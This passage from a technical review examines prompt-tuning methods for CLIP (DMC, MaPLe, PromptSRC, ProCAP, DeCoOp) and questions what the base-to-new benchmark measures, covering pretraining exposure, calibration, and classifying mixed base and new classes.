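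Marouf and colleagues' own remedy, Decoupled Mode Connectivity or DMC, gives each aim its own prompt. It builds on MERGETUNE, another method from 2026, which takes a finished CoOp or KgCoOp prompt and continues to train it. If $\hat f$ denotes the class vectors of the finished prompt and $f$ those of the prompt in training, MERGETUNE minimises

$$L_{CE}(f) + \lambda R(f,w) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha\, L_{CE}\big(\hat f + \alpha(f-\hat f)\big)$$

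with every mixture rescaled to length 1. The last term averages over values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It is small only if all classifiers on the straight line between the old and the new class vectors also do well on base images.

DMC changes this procedure as follows:

1. Make two copies of the finished prompt. One becomes the specialisation prompt, with class vectors $f^{s}$, and the other the generalisation prompt, with class vectors $f^{g}$.
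2. Train the specialisation prompt with cross-entropy on base images. A small extra term, the Visual Anchor $L_{VA}$, keeps its class probabilities for each image near those of untuned CLIP, without using the label.
3. Train the generalisation prompt with the penalty $R$, so that it returns towards CLIP.
4. At every step, draw a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, mix the two sets of class vectors, and add the cross-entropy loss of the mixed classifier. This term updates both prompts.
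5. After training, fix $\alpha$ at 0.20 and compute the mixed class vectors once. Classifying an image then costs no more than with a single prompt.

The mixture and the full objective are

$$\tilde f(\alpha) = f^{g} + \alpha\,(f^{s} - f^{g}) \quad \text{(rescaled to length 1)}$$

$$L_{DMC} = L_{CE}(f^{s}) + 0.5\,L_{VA} + 8\,R(f^{g}, w) + 4\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha L_{CE}(\tilde f(\alpha))$$

On four datasets, the generalisation prompt's class vectors came close to CLIP's, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 within 10 epochs, while the specialisation prompt's ended further away, between about 0.45 and 0.65. The generalisation prompt still learns something useful from the base images through the mixed loss. When Marouf and colleagues replaced its class vectors with CLIP's own, the harmonic mean fell by 2.5 points on Flowers102 and 7.4 on EuroSAT.

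Why should mixing two prompts be better than training one compromise? Marouf and colleagues consider a prompt that consists of a single number $\theta$, with one aim that wants it at $a$ and another that wants it at $b$. Minimising $(1-\lambda)(\theta-a)^2 + \lambda(\theta-b)^2$ gives

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)a + \lambda b$$

Two separate numbers can reach $a$ and $b$ exactly, but mixing them gives the same points between $a$ and $b$ as before. In one dimension, then, separation only postpones the choice of compromise until after training. In a space of many dimensions, two prompts can improve on a single prompt only if the path between them passes through better classifiers than the single prompt reaches. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

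The gain in the experiments was modest. The average of the harmonic means for the 11 datasets rose from 70.83 for CoOp to 76.45 with MERGETUNE and 77.23 with DMC, both starting from CoOp. Most of the improvement therefore comes from continued training with a penalty, and the second prompt adds 0.78. Starting from KgCoOp, DMC only matched the published KgCoOp result.

Base and new accuracy both rose on nine of the 11 datasets when DMC replaced MERGETUNE on a CoOp prompt, based on the best of three runs for each method. On UCF101, an action dataset, base accuracy rose from 82.04% to 86.45% and new accuracy from 78.33% to 79.34%. On StanfordCars, base accuracy rose from 71.94% to 79.19%, but new accuracy fell from 75.12% to 74.70%. When the methods started from KgCoOp instead, both accuracies rose on only four datasets.

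Some of this advantage may come from unequal evaluation. Marouf and colleagues evaluated DMC at the point in training with the best accuracy on held-out base images, but evaluated MERGETUNE at the end. They also did not fully control for size. A single CoOp prompt with twice as many tuned values as DMC scored lower on four datasets, but it had no penalty to keep it near CLIP. A larger MERGETUNE prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

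In an ablation on four datasets, DMC without the penalty $R$ averaged 78.07, below MERGETUNE's 81.48, because both prompts drifted to the same solution. Adding $R$ raised the average to 81.84, and the Visual Anchor added another 0.11. The two solutions were again nearly identical when Marouf and colleagues applied DMC to MMA, a method that inserts small trainable layers called adapters into both encoders. The two sets of class vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.996, so mixing them had little effect, and the result was 6.56 points below the published MMA result.

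### Prompts in both encoders and the best scores of 2026

DMC tests an explanation of the trade-off, but its score is far below the highest. PromptSRC, published in 2023, averages 79.77 by the same calculation and, like most of the leading methods, also tunes the image side.

MaPLe introduced this approach earlier in 2023. It places learned vectors $P^t$ before the class name and learned vectors $P^v$ among the pieces of the image, and a learned projection ties the two sets together. With $E$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, the score of class $k$ is

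$$\cos\big(E(P^v, x),\; g(P^t, \text{name}_k)\big)$$

MaPLe leaves the weights of both encoders unchanged, but its tuning changes the image vectors as well as the class vectors. Its published averages, 82.28% on base classes and 75.14% on new ones, are both higher than KgCoOp's, even though changing the image vectors could also have harmed new classes. EuroSAT accounts for more than half of the difference on new classes, possibly because its satellite images are unlike most of CLIP's pretraining data and benefit from a change in how the encoder processes them.

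PromptSRC combines prompts in both encoders with several restraints. It keeps the tuned image and text vectors, and the class scores computed from them, close to those of untuned CLIP, and it also constrains the prompts themselves. In outline, with $D$ for a measure of difference, $v^0$ for the untuned image vector and $p^0$ for the untuned class probabilities, its loss is

$$L_{CE} + \lambda_1 D(v, v^0) + \lambda_2 D(f, w) + \lambda_3 D(p, p^0)$$

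Its published averages are 84.26% on base classes and 76.10% on new ones.

In a 2026 comparison by Abbas and colleagues, their own method, ProCAP, had the highest harmonic mean, 81.33%, with 85.43% accuracy on base classes and 77.61% on new ones. These figures are for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. ProCAP extends MaPLe in three ways. The image and text prompts exchange information in both directions at nine layers. Each prompt value has a learned mean and variance, and a penalty keeps this distribution near a standard normal one. An additional loss draws images towards their class's text vector.

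ProCAP's harmonic mean is only 0.22 higher than that of SkipT, a 2025 method that scores 81.11 in the same comparison. That difference is about one standard deviation across ProCAP's runs. HI²MA, another 2026 method, is slightly more accurate than ProCAP on new classes, at about 78.0%.

It is also hard to tell which part of ProCAP produces the gain. On four datasets, Abbas and colleagues report an average harmonic mean of 79.46 for a MaPLe-style baseline and 84.86 for the full method. Removing any one component lowers this average by less than a point. The components may partly replace one another, or the gain may come partly from the training recipe, such as templates written for each dataset.

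Methods also differ in the information they use beyond CLIP and the 16 images per class. According to Marouf and colleagues, CoPrompt (2024) and ATPrompt (2025) use knowledge from a language model or a teacher model. The language model may already have information about the new classes, so scores such as CoPrompt's harmonic mean of 80.48 do not measure tuning alone. KgCoOp, MaPLe, PromptSRC, CaPT and DMC rely on CLIP and the class names, and ProCAP uses no outside descriptions either.

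| Method | Year | Main change | Base | New | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | No tuning | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CoOp | 2021 | One shared text prompt | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoCoOp | 2022 | Prompt depends on the image | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |
| KgCoOp | 2023 | Penalty for leaving CLIP | 80.73 | 73.60 | 77.00 |
| MaPLe | 2023 | Prompts in both encoders | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |
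| PromptSRC | 2023 | Both encoders, with penalties | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |
| CoPrompt | 2024 | Outside knowledge | 84.00 | 77.23 | 80.48 |
| CoOp with CaPT | 2025 | Prompt depends on the class name | 81.32 | 73.92 | 77.44 |
| ProCAP | 2026 | Both encoders, linked prompts | 85.43 | 77.61 | 81.33 |

### Movement along the trade-off, or a shift?

On the benchmark, early methods traded accuracy on base classes for accuracy on new ones, but later methods improved both. CoCoOp and KgCoOp were about two points less accurate than CoOp on base classes but much more accurate on new ones. Average accuracy on both groups then rose from KgCoOp to MaPLe, again with PromptSRC, and again with ProCAP. These last three methods are also more accurate than untuned CLIP on both groups.

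The harmonic mean exaggerates the shift, because it can rise without any improvement on new classes. The tester specifies which list of class names goes with each image, so a program could use CoOp for base images and untuned CLIP for new ones. It would score 82.69% on base classes and 74.22% on new ones, a harmonic mean of 78.23. That is higher than the harmonic mean of CoCoOp, KgCoOp or CoOp with CaPT, and only 0.32 points below MaPLe's. If ProCAP's accuracy on new classes were equal to CLIP's, its harmonic mean would still be 79.43.

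Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FVG-PT*, build a refined version of this switch into their method. For base images, it uses adapters trained to concentrate on the main object, which an outside segmentation model picks out. For new images it leaves the adapters out and mixes the class scores $z$ of the tuned prompt with those of untuned CLIP:

$$z = (1-b)\,z_{\text{tuned}} + b\,z_{\text{CLIP}}$$

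A small network sets $b$ for each image based on how certain the two predictions are and how well they agree. The program needs the image's group to select between the two procedures.

Li and colleagues attribute many errors of tuned prompts to attention drifting from the main object to the background. Their Grad-CAM heat maps highlight the image regions that most influence a class score. CoOp leaves the image encoder's weights and inputs unchanged, so the encoder processes each image as before. But moving a class vector can change the highlighted regions, so the drift with CoOp may be another symptom of misplaced class vectors.

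The clearest evidence of a real shift is accuracy on new classes above CLIP's, but a large part of that gain comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where ProCAP reaches 84.74% and CLIP 64.05%. On the other ten datasets, new-class accuracy averages 75.24% for CLIP, 76.32% for PromptSRC and 76.90% for ProCAP. On ImageNet, which has by far the most classes, ProCAP reaches 70.00% on new classes, slightly below the 70.43% CoCoOp reached in 2022.

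A developer using one of these methods must also choose how far to favour the new classes by setting the weight of a penalty, the length of training or the proportion of a mixture. Base images are a poor guide for this choice. In DMC, accuracy on held-out base images keeps rising as $\alpha$ increases, so a developer with only these images would choose a value near 1 instead of 0.20.

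## Does the benchmark test generalisation or the pretrained model?

A new class in the base-to-new test is new to the tuning step, but CLIP may already have seen captioned photographs of it in pretraining. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, consider it almost certain that CLIP's pretraining data overlaps with the standard test datasets, although outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not released the data. If they are right, accuracy on new classes mainly measures what CLIP learned about those classes in pretraining, and a tuning method can score well just by preserving that knowledge.

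### Accuracy and pretraining frequency

Exposure can be counted for CLIP models that other groups have trained on public data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did this for ten CLIP models and 17 classification datasets, including all 11 in the base-to-new benchmark. For each class they counted the pretraining pairs in which the caption contained the class name and an image-tagging program also found the class in the picture. Average zero-shot accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this count $f$:

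$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of pairs therefore adds the same number of points. If a model scored 40% on classes with 1,000 pairs and 50% on classes with 10,000, it would need about 100,000 pairs per class to reach 60%.

The straight line describes averages over groups of classes with similar counts, and these averages hide much of the variation between classes. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) plots accuracy class by class for two CLIP models, each trained on 400 million public pairs, and finds only a weak correlation with frequency. Both models do well on some of the rare classes, most of which are specialised biological categories such as the barn spider, so frequency is not a reliable predictor of accuracy on a single class. Common objects may also be easier to recognise for other reasons, so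 the correlation alone does not prove that exposure causes the accuracy.

One possible explanation is that frequent classes have more near-copies of the test images in the pretraining data. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a corpus of 200 million and trained CLIP on the rest. This affected accuracy drastically, but the logarithmic trend remained. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues had found a milder effect in earlier work, which they describe in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). CLIP still generalised well after they removed about 12 million images resembling six test sets.

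But removing near-copies does not make a test category unfamiliar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 16 million images in the same corpus were drawings, paintings and other renditions. When they trained CLIP on only 57 million natural photographs, it did noticeably worse on test sets of renditions. Their experiment changed the style of the images, not the classes, but a similar problem could affect the base-to-new test, because the pretraining data can contain thousands of tulips without containing any of the test photographs.

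### Removing a class from the training data

Holding a class out of training is a more direct test than counting. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) combined an image encoder trained to classify ImageNet photographs with a separately trained language model. Both had already learned the test concepts, such as pizza and umbrella. They then trained the connection between the two models on image–text pairs, leaving out those for a few of these concepts.

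The largest model tested was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters and generates answers to questions about images. It named the held-out concept in 21.5% of the test images, against 87.3% after training on the full data. One answer described a pizza as a round pie with a crust instead of naming it. A much smaller model, which matches images to prompts as CLIP does, picked the right one of 1,000 prompts 3.8% of the time, against 81.0% with the full data. Recognising an object in images and its name in text was not enough without examples that paired the two. The experiment covered only a few concepts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% runs from 12% to 33%. CLIP's pretraining also differs from this setup because it trains both encoders together on far more pairs.

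Kravets and colleagues tried to remove classes from CLIP. Because they could not retrain it without its original data, they used an unlearning method that shrinks the parameters important for one dataset but not for others. Zero-shot accuracy fell to a few per cent at most on the target dataset and by about three points or less on five unrelated datasets. They then tuned the altered model on one to 16 labelled images per class. CoOp averaged 15.3% over seven datasets, compared with 71.4% on the original model, and PromptSRC averaged 20.1%, compared with 74.7%.

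These classes all had tuning images, so they correspond to base classes. So even on base classes, high accuracy seems to depend on what CLIP learned in pretraining. Accuracy would presumably be no higher on a new class, for which the model is given only a name.

Unlearning classes might damage a model in ways that never training on them would not. To check this, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet without its dogs, its birds or its vehicles. The models scored between 6% and 8% on the missing group and about 50% on the other classes. Unlearning the same groups from a model trained on all of ImageNet gave similar scores of 4% to 5% on those groups. Leaving out all dogs is harsher than the base-to-new split, though, because in that split the model has usually trained on many breeds related to a new one.

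A model can also recognise something new by combining parts that it has seen. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched two sets of captioned photographs for combinations of objects that had each appeared in a model's pretraining data, but never together. CLIP models matched these photographs to their captions almost as well as they matched photographs of familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies in the pretraining data predicted how well the models did.

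So CLIP can have a fair chance of recognising a test class that was missing from its pretraining data. It might recognise a wind farm because it has seen turbines and fields, but it could not identify a new car in this way if the car's name is an arbitrary word. Seeing only some of the test classes can even do harm. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP generalised less well to sketches when its training sketches showed some of the test classes than when they showed other classes. Tuning on base classes has a similar effect.

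### A high score without tuning for new classes

If pretraining largely determines accuracy on new classes, a better pretrained model should raise it more than a better tuning method does. Bensaid and colleagues, whose Gaussian model compared the value of names and images, tested this on the standard 11 datasets with 16 images per base class. They froze the encoders and trained only a linear probe, a logistic regression on the image vectors, for the base classes. For the new classes they used the encoder's zero-shot classifier, so training the probe could neither lower nor raise accuracy on them.

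Their best encoder was PE-Core-L, a recent vision-language model of the larger ViT-L/14 size. The table lists it alongside encoders of the ViT-B/16 size used in most of the literature. DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text, supplied extra image features for the base classes only.

| Encoder | Method | Base | New | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | No tuning | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
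| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DeAR | 85.9 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| CLIP and DINOv3, both ViT-B/16 | Probe | 88.8 | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| PE-Core, ViT-B/16 | Probe | 89.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| PE-Core, ViT-B/16 | CoOp | 89.2 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| PE-Core, ViT-B/16 | KgCoOp | 88.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| PE-Core, ViT-B/16 | PromptSRC | 90.2 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| PE-Core-L, ViT-L/14 | Probe | 92.7 | 88.9 | 90.8 |

DeAR, from 2026, has the highest harmonic mean that Bensaid and colleagues found among published methods without extra data. The probe on PE-Core-L beats it by 8.1 points. Replacing DeAR's new accuracy with the 88.9% that PE-Core-L reaches untuned, while keeping DeAR's base accuracy, would raise its harmonic mean to 87.4, so 4.7 of the 8.1 points come from the untuned classifier. The encoder's larger size is not the main reason, because the best published result they list for CLIP at the ViT-L/14 size has a new accuracy of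 79.6%, below the 85.8% that PE-Core reaches untuned at the smaller size.

Like the switch between CoOp and CLIP described earlier, the combination of CLIP and DINOv3 gets a high score while only matching CLIP on new classes. Its harmonic mean is 80.9, higher than PromptSRC's published 79.97.

These results show that scores from different encoders cannot be used to rank tuning methods, but the choice of method still affects how well a given encoder recognises new classes. On PE-Core at the ViT-B/16 size, CoOp lowered accuracy on new classes by 4.5 points, from 85.8% to 81.3%. KgCoOp, which penalises moving away from the hand-written prompt, raised it by 1.0 point, and PromptSRC, which also restrains changes on the image side, raised it by 0.5. On SigLIP, another vision-language model of that size, CoOp lowered it by only about one point, compared with 11 points on the original CLIP.

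The evidence for harm is stronger than for improvement. KgCoOp's gain is an average over three runs and 11 datasets, and an 11-point rise on EuroSAT alone would produce it. PromptSRC's figure comes from a single valid seed. In 20 of its runs on PE-Core, training collapsed to the loss of a model that gives every class the same probability. Bensaid and colleagues repeated each of these runs once with the same seed and excluded the 14 that collapsed again. They note that this rule favours PromptSRC.

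They also tried two ways of using base images to improve the probe's new-class classifier. One predicted new classes' weights from the weights of base classes with similar names, and the other trained a single probe in which each new class had only its name as an example. Neither beat the zero-shot classifier on validation data.

None of this shows why PE-Core is so accurate on new classes. It may have been trained on more captioned images of them, or it may have learned more from each image. Some image encoders are deliberately trained on images like those in the benchmark. According to Bensaid and colleagues, DINOv2's developers selected web images that resembled the training images of nine of the 11 benchmark datasets. They removed near-copies of the test images. The developers of its successor, DINOv3, also selected images by similarity, but did not list the datasets they used for comparison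 or document removing near-copies.

### The hand-written prompts

As Zhou and colleagues pointed out, the untuned baseline also benefits from prompts that people had adjusted using both the base and new classes. CoOp starts from the plain "a photo of a" and has to learn any further context from the base classes alone.

Methods that stay close to the hand-written prompt share some of this advantage. In the runs on PE-Core, KgCoOp's penalty used each dataset's hand-written prompt as its reference. KgCoOp's lead of 5.5 points over CoOp on new classes may therefore come partly from the penalty and partly from the wording of those prompts. Repeating the comparison with a single generic prompt for all datasets, or with prompts chosen using only the base classes, could separate the two effects.

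### What would a cleaner test need?

The simplest way to rule out exposure during pretraining is to test on categories that did not exist when the data were collected. *Grounding Descriptions in Images informs Zero-Shot Visual Recognition* (2024) includes a small test, Products-2023, with 1,500 images of products launched after 2023 in 27 categories. CLIP classified 33.65% correctly, the generative model LLaVA 42.08%, and the paper's model, GRAIN, which uses descriptions written by a language model, 45.24%. Guessing would give about 4%.

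Models can therefore recognise some categories that are newer than their training data. But a new product may look like its predecessor or share part of its name, so it may not be entirely new to the model. The test also has no base classes and no tuning step. LLaVA dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to the much stronger generative models of late 2026.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models, released between 2021 and 2025, on a larger collection of 560 concepts, including a group of "time-lagged" ones. No model recognised 80% of the full set or 60% of a harder subset. But the collection is less suitable than it first appears, because they selected the images by their similarity scores in one of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models and did not check when a concept first appeared or whether it was in a model's pretraining data.

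This selection also complicates comparisons over time, because the harder subset consists of images that the 2021 CLIP model matched poorly to their concepts. Average recognition on that subset rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 52.4% for those from 2025, compared with a rise from 61.6% to 72.5% on the full set. The task also differs from the base-to-new test. A model "recognises" a concept if the concept's similarity to the image exceeds a threshold, so it does not have to choose between competing names.

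A base-to-new test with unfamiliar classes could combine parts of these designs:

1. Use an encoder with public pretraining data, and remove every pair whose caption or image contains one of the new classes. Alternatively, use categories that appeared after the data were collected.
2. Provide a short description along with each name, because a text encoder cannot know what a recently coined name refers to.
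3. Include a second group of new classes that the encoder did see in pretraining, matched as closely as possible for difficulty.
4. Choose prompts and settings without using either group of new classes.
5. Tune on the same base classes, and compare the tuning loss on the two groups.

The last step is to test whether a method that preserves accuracy on familiar classes also does so on classes the encoder has never seen. This requires pretraining an encoder from scratch or collecting new images. An easier first step would be to run the tuning methods on a CLIP model with public pretraining data and report the accuracy lost through tuning separately for new classes that are rare and common in that data. Udandarao and colleagues have already released their frequency data, which cover all 11 datasets.

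## What changes when base and new images arrive mixed?

All the base and new accuracies so far were measured by giving the model only the names from the image's own group. An app that identifies flowers doesn't know the group in advance. A photograph may show any of the 102 species, so the correct name must also score higher than the 51 names in the other group. This requires a third ability, base-to-new detection, which is deciding whether an image belongs to the base or the new group. A model that chooses from the joint list does this implicitly when it compares its highest base score with its highest new score.

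The CoCoOp paper reported one such test in 2022. CoOp and CoCoOp were tuned on base classes, then compared with untuned CLIP when each model had to choose among all the class names in a dataset. Accuracy over the 11 datasets averaged 65.22% for CLIP, 65.55% for CoOp and 69.13% for CoCoOp. When base and new classes were tested separately, the averages of the two accuracies were 71.78%, 72.96% and 76.08%, so mixing the groups lowered each method's accuracy by roughly seven points. CoOp's accuracy fell the most, and its lead over CLIP was only a third of a point, compared with 13 points on base classes alone.

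### The bias towards base classes

Older zero-shot systems did far worse on the joint list. Chao and colleagues tested five methods on 50 kinds of animal, ten of them new, and on 200 bird species, 50 of them new. The most accurate method was a version of SynC, which builds a classifier for a new class from its description. It classified 73.4% of the new animals correctly when the options were the ten new names, but only 0.4% when the options were all 50. Its accuracy on base animals was 81.0% in both tests. On birds, its accuracy on new species fell from 54.4% to 13.2%, while its accuracy on base species fell by one point. Nearly all the errors the longer list added were new-class images given base-class names.

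Chao and colleagues attribute this to training. All the labelled images show base classes, so the scoring functions for base classes never encounter a new-class image that they should reject. Base scores therefore tend to be higher, whatever the image shows. If the two groups of scores differ mainly by an offset, subtracting a constant $\gamma$ from every base score should help:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \big(s_c(x) - \gamma\,[c \text{ is a base class}]\big)$$

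Here $s_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$, and the bracket is 1 for base classes and 0 for new ones. Suppose the best base name scores 0.82 and the best new name 0.75. With $\gamma = 0$ the system picks the base name, and with $\gamma = 0.10$ it picks the new one. Changing $\gamma$ does not change the order of names within each group.

A large $\gamma$ sends every image to the new group, and a large negative one sends every image to the base group. Between these extremes, each value gives one pair of accuracies on the joint list. Plotting these pairs gives the seen-unseen accuracy curve, and the area under it, between 0 and 1, summarises the trade-off. On the animals, SynC with the subtracted constant reached an area of 0.583. A two-stage alternative, which first used a statistical model of base-class images to detect new ones, reached 0.424.

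A developer must choose $\gamma$ without any images of new classes. Le Cacheux and colleagues hold some base classes out of training and treat them as new. They also set aside a fifth of the images of the remaining classes, train on the rest, and keep the $\gamma$ that gives the best harmonic mean on the images left out of training. Then they retrain on all the base classes and subtract the same $\gamma$ at test time. Averaged over eight methods, the harmonic mean rose from 28.5 to 41.1 on birds and from 28.2 to 56.7 on animals. In generalised zero-shot learning, the harmonic mean combines two accuracies on the joint list, so it falls when a model confuses the two groups, unlike the base-to-new score of the same name.

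They also found that weaker regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple, works better on the mixed test. A strong penalty helps with new classes by making the model less dependent on which classes it trained on, but it also makes the model fit the base classes less closely. Choosing the penalty for the mixed task raised the averages a little further, to 42.2 and 57.1.

The problem is much milder in CLIP, probably in part because the same pretrained text encoder produces the class vectors for both base and new classes, so their scores start on a similar scale. In one set of 2024 experiments, CoOp still classified 57.73% of new-class images correctly on the joint list, compared with 65.49% for untuned CLIP.

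### Confidence after tuning

A detector often relies on confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts. If confidence is high for base images and lower for new ones, a simple threshold can separate them. Tuning seems to make this harder. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found that tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes, where they are right more often than their probabilities imply, and overconfident on new classes, where they are right less often.

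The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the $N$ test images into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of images in bin $m$. A bin in which the model is 80% confident but only 60% accurate contributes a difference of 20 points, weighted by its share of the images. Sharifdeen and colleagues report these averages over the 11 datasets:

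| Model | Error on base classes | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 |
| MaPLe | 3.19 | 5.76 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 | 3.71 |

CoOp's calibration error on new classes is almost three times CLIP's. KgCoOp, which penalises moving away from CLIP, has a lower error than CLIP on these classes, so tuning does not always make a model overconfident on new classes.

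*M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for nine tuning methods on CLIP. Tuning raised the average error from 3.79 to 4.54 on base classes and from 4.65 to 5.98 on new ones. On SigLIP, tuning reduced the error on base classes from 4.64 to 2.75 but raised it on new classes from 3.22 to 4.31.

Their explanation is geometric. If the angle between the vectors of classes $j$ and $k$ is $\theta$, the model's preference for one over the other has a limit:

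$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le \frac{2}{\tau}\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

Tuning that moves base class vectors closer together would therefore cap confidence on base images. But at CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01, two vectors would have to be less than about 1.7 degrees apart for the cap to keep a two-class probability below 95%, so the inequality alone is too loose to explain ordinary underconfidence. The account is also hard to reconcile with Marouf and colleagues' view that cross-entropy widens the angles between base classes.

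When Ahamed and colleagues added a term to MaPLe's loss that pushes class vectors apart, the error on base classes fell from 3.29 to 2.49, but the error on new classes rose from 6.18 to 6.80 and accuracy on them fell by 3.58 points. A term that ties each vector to its untuned position lowered the error on new classes to 4.28 and left the base error almost unchanged. With both terms, the error was 2.80 on base classes and 4.08 on new ones. Using both terms with CoOp lowered its errors to 2.94 on base classes and 4.75 on new ones, close to those of untuned CLIP.

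Better confidence estimates do not necessarily make the mixed test easier. These studies measured confidence with base and new names in separate lists. One common correction divides all the scores by the same temperature. This leaves the highest-scoring name unchanged, so it cannot change a prediction from a base name to a new one or the reverse. Chao and colleagues' constant can change the prediction because it alters the scores of only one group.

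### Splitting the decision in two

*DECOOP* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how well models distinguish base images from new ones. (This Zhou and Yang are not the pair who led the work on CoOp.) It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen base image gets a higher base-group score than a randomly chosen new image. Guessing gives 50%. With the highest base-class probability as the score, untuned CLIP averaged 80.67% and CoOp 75.81%. On EuroSAT's satellite images, the figures were 56.40% and 52.26%, barely better than guessing.

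So CLIP is better at separating the groups and CoOp is better at naming base classes. To combine them, Zhou and colleagues split the probability of a class into two factors. Let $G$ be the group that contains class $y$. Knowing the class settles the group, so the probability of $y$ equals the probability of $y$ and $G$ together, and the definition of conditional probability gives

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid G, x)\,P(G \mid x)$$

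The first factor classifies the image within one group, and the second detects which group it belongs to. Suppose CLIP assigns an image of a new flower a probability of 0.40 for a base species, 0.36 for the correct new species and 0.24 for another new species. The new group has a total probability of 0.60, and the correct species has a probability of 0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.60 within it. Multiplying the two factors gives the original 0.36. On the joint list, CLIP predicts the base species because 0.40 is the highest single probability, even though the new group is more probable as a whole.

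Their basic method turns this into a rule for routing images. It compares CLIP's highest base-class probability with its highest new-class probability. If the base-class probability is at least as high, the method uses CoOp's prediction; otherwise it uses CLIP's. The comparison serves as a detector, replacing the tester who previously had to name the group to switch between CoOp and CLIP.

A theorem accompanies the method. It concerns the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P(y \mid x)$ for the correct class $y$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss consists of a naming part, $-\log P(y \mid G, x)$, and a group part, $-\log P(G \mid x)$. The theorem assumes that:

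- CLIP's average naming loss is at most $\delta$ on both base and new images.
- The tuned model's average naming loss on base images is at most $\delta - \Delta$.
- CLIP's average group loss is at most $\epsilon$.
- A proportion $\alpha$ of the test images are base images.

CLIP's total loss is then at most $\epsilon + \delta$. If the tuned model takes over the naming of base classes, the bound becomes

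$$\alpha(\delta - \Delta + \epsilon) + (1-\alpha)(\delta + \epsilon) = \epsilon + \delta - \alpha\Delta$$

### What the theorem leaves open

A tuned model can have a lower upper bound on its loss than CLIP and still have a higher loss. Suppose there are equal numbers of base and new images, and CLIP has a group loss of 0.2 and a naming loss of 0.4 on base images and 1.0 on new ones. The smallest $\delta$ that bounds the naming loss on both kinds of image is 1.0. If the tuned model has a naming loss of 0.6 on base images, it does worse on them than CLIP but still satisfies the assumption with $\Delta = 0.4$. The bound falls from 1.2 to 1.0, while the actual loss rises from 0.9 to 1.0.

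Comparing the two systems' losses directly avoids this problem. Both have the same group loss and the same naming loss on new images, so the combination's total loss is lower than CLIP's by exactly $\alpha$ times the reduction in average naming loss on base images. The total loss therefore falls if tuning lowers the naming loss on base test images.

But the proof in Zhou and colleagues' appendix is for a system that multiplies the two factors, whereas the method routes each image to one model. If CoOp could choose only among base names, it would assign zero probability to the correct name of any new image sent to it by mistake, and the cross-entropy would be infinite. If CoOp can choose from the full list, the loss is finite but includes CoOp's own group loss, which the theorem's assumptions don't cover. A smaller mismatch is that the proof requires the total probability of each group, whereas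 the router compares the highest single probability in each. In the flower example, the totals favour the new group, but the router picks the base group.

The published results suggest that CoOp did choose from the full list. With routing, accuracy on new images over that list rose from CLIP's 65.49% to 68.15%. When CLIP's top name is a new class, the router sends the image to CLIP and returns the same name, so these images cannot add to the gain. The extra 2.66 points must come from new images that the detector wrongly sent to CoOp and CoOp named correctly. Overall accuracy was 68.03% with routing, against 63.92% for CLIP and 65.57% for CoOp. Routing therefore works in practice, partly because CoOp correctly names some misrouted images, an effect the theorem does not describe.

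The theorem also does not predict performance on new classes in advance. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are averages over test images that include new classes, so a developer cannot estimate them from base images without assuming something about how base and new classes are related. Even if both values were known, the bound would limit the error rate only if it were below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A wrong answer means that the correct class had a probability of at most one half, so the loss was at least $\log 2$. The error rate is therefore at most the bound divided by $\log 2$.

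### Detectors trained on pretend-new classes

The full method, DeCoOp, replaces CLIP's detector with trained ones. As with Le Cacheux and colleagues' constant, some base classes play the part of new classes:

1. Split the base classes into pretend-base and pretend-new classes. Make three such splits, so that every base class is pretend-new at least once.
2. For each split, tune a prompt to name the pretend-base images correctly and to give them more certain predictions than the pretend-new images.
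3. Choose a threshold for each detector that best separates its two groups of training images, and average the three thresholds.
4. Tune a classifier to go with each detector. It learns the labels of the images that its detector accepts as base and imitates CLIP on the rest.
5. At test time, add the names of the real new classes. If all three detectors score an image below the threshold, use CLIP. Otherwise use the classifier that belongs to the highest-scoring detector.

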